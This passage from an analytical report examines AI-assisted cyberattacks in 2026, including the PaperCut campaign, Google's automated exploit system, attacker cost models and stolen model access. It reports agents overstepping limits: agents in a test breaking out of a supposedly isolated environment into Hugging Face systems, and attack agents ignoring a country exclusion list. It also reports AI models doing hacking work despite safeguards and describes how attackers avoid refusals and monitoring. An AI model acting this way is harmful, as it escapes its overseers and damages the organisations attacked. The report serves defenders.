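In *Sovereign by necessity?*, University of Surrey researchers Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) accept Anthropic's description of the campaign. But they also suggest that some AI companies' announcements about dangerous models amount to "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", a term for marketing that works by alarming people. They note that independent analysts found the group's tools unsophisticated and largely open source. The coordination and the volume of work were new.

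Anthropic's motive is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 80–90%, but a weaker reason to doubt the whole story, because the report also contains details that make Claude look bad. Later incidents reported by other organisations make the general claim easier to believe.

### Software that turns fixes into attacks

Google's researchers have since seen attackers hand more of their work to AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. In November, Google said it had for the first time seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with no person involved.

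The evidence came from a server that an attacker had left exposed. It held the system described earlier, which turns published fixes into attacks and was connected to several language models. It also held data stolen from victims and scripts for later stages of an intrusion, such as exploring internal networks. According to Help Net Security, the system was labelled a "pilot" in a configuration file comment, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

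NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google didn't say how many organisations the attacker had hit, or establish that any exploit the system had written led to the stolen data. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so the attacker could have got in another way. Google also advertised its own AI security products in the same announcement. TechRadar's headline, *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, therefore goes further than the published evidence. Google found an unattended attack system alongside data stolen in real attacks, which is good evidence that criminals are trying full automation but not that it works well.

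Google also said that such tools currently "trade stealth for velocity", leaving distinctive traffic and code that make them easier to catch. The UK's NCSC, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, similarly said in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

An attacker can still benefit from giving up stealth, because defenders have to respond in time as well as notice the intrusion. Suppose defenders notice 10% of a careful human intruder's mistakes and respond in time to 80% of those. They stop the intruder after 8% of mistakes. If they notice 60% of a fast agent's mistakes but respond in time to only 10% of those, they stop it after 6%, so the agent is slightly safer despite being much noisier. This works only for attackers who can finish quickly, which rules out a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year. According to TechRadar, Google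 expects espionage groups that depend on stealth to use these tools selectively.

Many AI-written exploits also don't work. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of broken exploit demonstrations then appeared online, most of them probably written by AI. An exploit is easy to check, but the people who published these either hadn't checked them or didn't care whether they worked, so defenders had to test them.

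### Google's count of exploited zero-days

A system that studies published fixes can only find known flaws. If AI were also helping attackers find unfixed flaws, the number of zero-days used in attacks should rise. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's yearly counts up to 2025, and Google's November report adds figures for 2026.

| Year | Exploited zero-days | Average per month |
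|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 78 | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 90 | 7.5, which Google rounds to 8 |
| 2026 | No full-year count | 11, with 22 in August |

August accounts for much of the rise. If the 2026 average covers January to August, attackers used about 88 zero-days in those eight months, and the seven months before August averaged about 9.4 a month. That is only slightly more than in 2023, when language models were poor at hacking.

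The rise in August was probably not ordinary variation. If zero-days appeared independently at an average of 11 a month, there would be 22 or more in only about one month in 450. But they aren't fully independent, because one group may use several in the same campaign. The count also includes every zero-day Google tracked, whether or not AI helped find it. Better detection or a few busy groups could have produced the same rise, so several more months at August's level would be much stronger evidence.

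Google has described a zero-day exploit that it thinks attackers developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), it bypassed two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity, in a popular administration tool. A criminal group planned to use it against many victims at once. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that the company's discovery of the exploit may have prevented this. SiliconANGLE adds that the criminals' mistakes in using the exploit probably also hindered the attack. The case suggests that AI can give criminals a working zero-day exploit, but they may still fail to carry out the attack.

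### The PaperCut campaign

An attack on PaperCut, a program organisations use to manage printing, left a far more detailed record. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attack traffic, watched the attacker's machines and published indicators that other defenders could check. It describes the attacker as probably Russian-speaking.

PaperCut's maker announced two flaws in the software on 27 August 2026. Four days later, the attacker downloaded the old and fixed versions, compared them and used AI to develop an exploit. The attacker tested it on servers in Africa and then built a small lab network with a vulnerable copy of PaperCut. The attacker broke into the first real victim just under four hours after starting work, and had full control of that victim's network about two hours later. The next morning, hundreds of agents began the main campaign and broke into 11 organisations in 26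 seconds.

This attack shows the advantage of offline search. Anyone can install PaperCut, so the attacker could practise on a copy, and one exploit then worked on hundreds of victims. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, inside OpenAI's Codex software.

GreyNoise counted 440 compromised systems, belonging to 395 identified organisations and some that it couldn't name. Nearly half were in education, probably because many schools and universities use PaperCut.

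| What the attacker obtained | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the PaperCut system | 440 | 100% |
| Passwords or other login credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Login secrets from the operating system or network | 147 | 33% |
| Full control of the victim's network accounts | 12 | 3% |

The sharp drop after the break-in fits the idea that moving through a live network is harder than building an exploit. But 3% isn't a success rate, because the attacker hadn't followed up on every victim when GreyNoise last looked. GreyNoise's timeline lists 78 break-ins for the first hour of the main campaign and eight cases of full control, or about 10%. When the attacker gained full control, it took between five and 144 minutes.

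GreyNoise attributes the longer delays, some lasting days, entirely to the attacker's inaction. The attacker's time or interest, rather than the agents' skill, may have limited the pace in those cases. This fits the argument that easier break-ins help criminals less when later stages still need a person.

A person directed the campaign, and the software prompted for permission to continue at least once on the first day. But the person's control was imperfect. The attacker listed 28 countries to avoid, yet 20 of the 440 systems were in eight of those countries. GreyNoise doesn't know why the agents didn't follow the list. Such mistakes could cause trouble for criminals who avoid certain countries because they fear the police there.

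Ordinary defences still worked in some cases. At least one target was behind a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests to a website, and the attack on it failed.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the logs of another attacker, whose agent looked for vulnerabilities, downloaded public exploits and tried them on targets by itself. In November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using an open-source security-testing agent against banks, hospitals, government bodies and other organisations since at least August.

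### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. They reached Hugging Face's production systems, and they found and used a zero-day, whereas most recorded attacks relied on familiar weaknesses. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed.

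People disagree mainly about who was responsible for the intrusion, and this dispute doesn't change what the intrusion shows about the models' hacking ability. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue", because people had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. OpenAI rejects the allegations.

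### Agents and professional testers on a university network

When a network's owner agrees to a test, researchers can count failures as well as successes. In 2025, a Stanford-led team compared ten professional testers with six existing AI agents and a new one called ARTEMIS on a live university network of about 8,000 machines (Lin, Jones et al., 2025, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*). ARTEMIS coordinates several agents and automatically sorts their findings.

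ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of the eleven vulnerabilities it submitted (82%) were valid. Existing agents such as Codex did worse than most of the professionals, so the software around a model evidently made a large difference. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional.

The agents made more false claims than the people did and struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface. They were better at searching the network of 8,000 machines systematically because they could do many things at once, while a professional has to pause the search to investigate a machine.

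The university had agreed to the test, so the agents didn't face defenders determined to throw them out. The agents had to find and demonstrate vulnerabilities, but didn't have to steal anything or stay hidden for weeks. ARTEMIS's exact rank means little because the study tested only ten professionals, and a few different recruits could have moved it several places. But the study is good evidence that by late 2025 an agent could do much of a professional tester's work on a real network.

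The comparison between people and agents doesn't measure uplift, because they worked separately. An uplift trial would randomly choose which participants could use a model and then give everyone the same task. If 20% of beginners would succeed alone and 40% would succeed with a model, researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They would also need a realistic network and enough time for beginners to learn from their mistakes.

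Incidents are a poor substitute for a controlled trial of how much AI helps attackers, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have done without it. Anthropic thinks less experienced groups could now run campaigns like GTG-1002's, but it also describes GTG-1002 as well resourced and professional. The PaperCut attacker may not have been a beginner either, because GreyNoise had been tracking attacks from the same address since July.

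According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC said that the AI agents it saw attackers use in the autumn of 2026 exploited old weaknesses and provided no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. It said the agents did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. If that is right, agents have so far mostly helped people who could already hack.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

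In late November 2026, British ministers blamed AI for an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits. The department detected it on the night of 26 November and took some services offline as a precaution. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that by 28 November the department was calling it a deliberate attempt to gain unauthorised access. Payments continued as normal.

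The claim about AI came two days later, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" it. His office said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI.

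The government hasn't said which tools the attackers used or which agency made the assessment. It also hasn't said whether an AI agent carried out the attack or a person did with a model's help. Nothing it has published supports a claim that AI ran the attack. IBTimes UK rightly warns against treating the assessment as a completed forensic finding.

Speed alone is weak evidence that AI carried out an attack, because attackers have used ordinary scripts for decades to try the same exploit or password on thousands of machines within minutes. An attacker's logs, or signs that the software adapted sensibly after each failure, would be more convincing. GreyNoise had evidence from the attacker's own machines in the PaperCut case, but the British government has released nothing comparable.

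Canada's government made a similar claim about its own networks on the same day. KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* found that neither government had published evidence. Both governments may be right, since the NCSC had already reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but a general rise doesn't show that AI was involved in a particular attack.

### The limits of incident reports

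Careless attackers are more likely to appear in incident reports than careful ones. Google learned about the unattended attack system because its operator had left a server exposed. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computers may leave no record with any AI company. The same bias weakens Google's remark about stealth, because the agents that investigators catch will tend to be noisy, and any that go undetected aren't counted.

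Failed attempts are missing too, because a company that blocks an attack usually has no reason to announce it and may not investigate it. Without them, nobody can calculate a success rate. The PaperCut attacker's tools listed 1,005 possible target addresses on the first day, but later searches changed the list, so dividing 440 by 1,005 would give a misleading rate.

The number of reported AI attacks can also rise when the total number of attacks doesn't. Suppose a country has 1,000 serious attacks a year. In the first year, attackers use AI in 100 of them, and investigators recognise it in 30% of those cases, so the public hears of 30. In the second year, attackers use AI in 500, and investigators, who now know what to look for, recognise it in 60%. The public hears of 300 AI attacks, ten times as many, although the total is still 1,000.

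Incident databases have problems too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from press articles, so counting its entries would mostly measure what journalists had written about. One entry, *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and groups several kinds of attack from 2025 and 2026 under one heading.

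Even an accurate count of attacks wouldn't show how much harm AI had caused. Some of PaperCut's customers would probably have lost data even if attackers hadn't used AI, because criminals had already exploited the program for extortion. To estimate the extra harm, researchers would need to know what attackers would have done without agents, and to compare total losses, such as ransoms and the cost of lost working days, over several years. The losses from most of the 440 systems are unknown, and GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, demand ransoms or hand the access to someone else.

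## Who can use these capabilities, and at what cost

Few attackers can get the Astra models in the form AISI tested on Zero Energy. The PaperCut attacker used a model from DeepSeek, whose leading models are open-weight. How much damage criminals can do with AI therefore depends partly on how long access to the best hacking models stays restricted, and on how much it costs to use the models they can get.

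### What safeguards change

AISI switches safeguards off to measure skill, because an evaluator can't tell whether a model that refuses a task could have done it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore warns that the Zero Energy results don't reflect how the models perform in public use. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests.

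AI companies monitor what customers do, ban accounts that look malicious, and train their models to refuse harmful requests. Refusals also hinder defenders, who often ask for the same things as attackers. For example, the manufacturer of the packaging company's gateway needs a test exploit to confirm that its fix works, but can't get one from a model that refuses all such requests.

Companies try to solve this by vetting customers. Through its Daybreak programme, OpenAI planned to give defenders versions of Astra with looser cyber safeguards. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. But vetting favours large, well-known defenders. The packaging company's administrator is unlikely to get into either programme and has to rely on the companies that make his software.

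Monitoring should hinder long attacks more than short ones. Suppose a provider has a 5% chance each hour of noticing an attack and stopping it. A one-hour attack would finish without being stopped 95% of the time. A 15.4-hour run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, would finish 45% of the time, and a 42.6-hour run, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would finish 11% of the time.

Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure. AISI counts safeguards and monitoring among the barriers a real attacker would face, while Mathur doubts that they would meaningfully stop an attack. The GTG-1002 campaign is evidence for both views, since Claude did most of the work despite its safeguards, but Anthropic noticed and banned the accounts.

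Restrictions on customers also don't prevent accidents inside the company that built the model, such as the Hugging Face intrusion. In August, OpenAI announced stricter controls on its own work with Astra, including isolated test environments, stronger protection for the model's parameters, and monitors that can interrupt risky actions during training and testing.

Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. Companies and public bodies in allied countries suddenly lost access. If such models become important for defence, a sudden ban could hurt defenders more than attackers, who may already be using something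 else.

### How far open-weight models lag

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. After a capability first appears in a closed model, defenders therefore have roughly until it appears in an open-weight model to prepare.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how far two Chinese open-weight models lagged behind closed models. For each one, AISI looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

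| Test | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag applies to the best open-weight model, and other open models can be further behind. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

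AISI gave every model the same tasks and token limits: five tries of up to 2.5 million tokens on each short task, and 100 million tokens per run on the range. It did not equalise spending, and the open models were much cheaper to run. It made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

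Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index instead and finds that GLM-5.3, a newer model, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The index puts models on a common scale, but they may not all have been tested under the same conditions.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. CAISI (2026) published the joint results on 23 July. In the table, the leading US models' ExploitBench score comes from The Decoder.

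| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws exploited for full control of V8 | No figure | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | No figure | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the best models of the day, but this is consistent with a lag of a few months. Its average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that AISI had reported for Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. When the best models improve quickly, a five-month lag means a very large gap in capability at any given time. The lag on exploits is harder to estimate. Mythos Preview, announced in April, had gained full control through 18 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 could not do this with any of them.

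The two institutes gave the models the same flaws and network, and the same limit of 100 million tokens per run on the range. They switched off the American models' safeguards but left Kimi K3's on, and those safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The table therefore compares what the models can do, not what a customer can get from them. A criminal using a public American model would face refusals, so the practical gap is smaller than the table suggests, and Kimi K3 may be more useful for some tasks.

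The assessment was preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone, and one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%. Still, that success shows that an open-weight model can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once it has access. Moonshot has since published the model's parameters, according to TechInformed.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC says hacking ability equal to Astra's will "likely become available in open models during 2027", Help Net Security reports. He bases this on open models lagging by four to six months. If the lag is four to seven months, the range AISI gives, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so an open-weight model would match it between March and June.

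The early end of those ranges seems optimistic for the open models. They lagged further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, and Zero Energy requires a very long attack. AISI also warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat jumps like those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Haigh's wording allows for a later date, since even with a lag of a full year, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra in September 2027.

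Restrictions on closed models are valuable if defenders use the delay they create, so Uren (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open-weight models makes it pointless to debate them. Verizon's median of 43 days to patch a known exploited flaw is well within the four-month delay. The delay helps much less for owners of devices that will never receive a fix.

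### The cost of one success

An attacker who succeeds with chance p on each independent attempt needs 1/p attempts on average. If each attempt costs C, then

expected cost per success = C / p

The average cost of a successful attack is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, which is C/p in the earlier formula for the smallest worthwhile ransom. The success rate usually matters more than the price of an attempt. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC put the cost of a full attempt at a simulated company attack at about £65 in March 2026, but no public model completed the attack, so no amount of money would have bought a success. At £65 per attempt, a model that succeeded three times in ten would cost about £217 per completed attack.

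In AISI's comparison, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On easy tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, a difference of about 45 times. V4-Pro's lower price was no advantage on attacks it couldn't finish.

Tokens are only part of an attacker's costs. The attacker may also need servers, time to check the model's claims, and some compensation for the risk of prison. The table uses invented numbers to compare an expensive, reliable model with a cheap, unreliable one.

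| | Expensive model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost per attempt | $100 | $2 |
| Success rate | 60% | 5% |
| Model cost per success | $167 | $40 |
| Cost per success with $50 of labour and servers per attempt | $250 | $1,040 |
| The same, with a 1-in-1,000 risk of an arrest that the attacker would pay $500,000 to avoid | $1,083 | $11,040 |

Counting only the cost of the model, the cheap model is four times better. But the attacker also incurs the other costs on every failed attempt, and with the risk of arrest included, the cheap model is ten times worse. An attacker who can't go to prison, such as an intelligence officer working from their own country, can ignore the risk of arrest in the last row.

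Setting up the operation also costs money. If the software around the model costs $20,000 to build, that adds $200 per break-in for a gang that breaks into 100 companies and $10,000 per break-in for one that breaks into two. Running an open-weight model requires hardware too. Woodward and Rogoyski say Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, so most users would have to rent machines.

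Every GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy succeeded, so the median cost of $168 per run was roughly the cost per success. That is small compared with a $60,000 ransom, so access, labour and the risk of arrest are more likely to limit a gang hoping for one.

### Stolen accounts

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes attackers who break into a company's cloud account and run AI models at its expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day in some cases, and that total bills reached as much as $1 million.

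One group often steals access to AI models and another resells it. A service called Jet Night advertises unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google thinks the service can make a profit at that price only if the access is stolen. One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

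Stolen access can cost more or less than the normal price. TechRadar reports advertised prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, depending on the service. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens on Zero Energy, which would cost between $7 and about $1,830 at those rates, compared with $168 at the normal price. The supply is also unreliable. Jet Night has announced several outages, which probably happened because victims discovered the theft and cancelled the keys.

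Google's figures measure victims' losses, not how much of the stolen access was used for hacking. Buyers may want it for ordinary programming. But the trade is becoming more organised, and Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that Google expects criminals to prefer it to the older practice of mining cryptocurrency on stolen computers.

### Which attackers gain

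Who gains most from AI depends on whether one measures the relative improvement in success rate or the number of extra break-ins. In a hypothetical example, AI raises a novice's success rate from 0.1% to 2% and a criminal group's from 20% to 40%. The novice's rate rises twentyfold while the group's doubles, but the group gains twenty extra break-ins per hundred attempts, compared with about two for the novice.

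States face the fewest obstacles. They can pay for the software built around a model, run open-weight models on their own hardware, and employ people who recognise a model's false claims. Help Net Security reports that Google found a group linked to China building an automated attack system, probably for espionage. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if attackers and defenders have similar tools for finding flaws, the advantage will come from what people can still add, such as rare skills, attacks on physical equipment, and insiders. Intelligence agencies are strong in all of these. But current AI agents are noisy, which makes them less useful to spies who need to stay hidden.

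Criminal groups can tolerate noisy attacks, and most of what agents do well suits them. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale (Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*). The PaperCut campaign fits this pattern. Experienced criminals already have ways to launder money, so they can turn more of their extra break-ins into income. They have probably seen the largest increase in number of attacks so far.

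The evidence about novices is the weakest. In a 2024 assessment, the NCSC said that skilled and unskilled attackers were already using AI and that its effects would be uneven. A later NCSC assessment judged it highly likely that AI tools would enable a wider range of state and non-state attackers to break into systems. Neither assessment is a measurement. AISI did not test how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

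Novices probably depend more than other attackers on what AI companies allow. They tend to use models as sold, with refusals and monitoring left on, and they are the least able to notice when an agent has invented a password or misjudged a target. Capable open-weight models would let them avoid the refusals, but they would still have to set up the agent, pay for the hardware and work out what to do with a stolen database.
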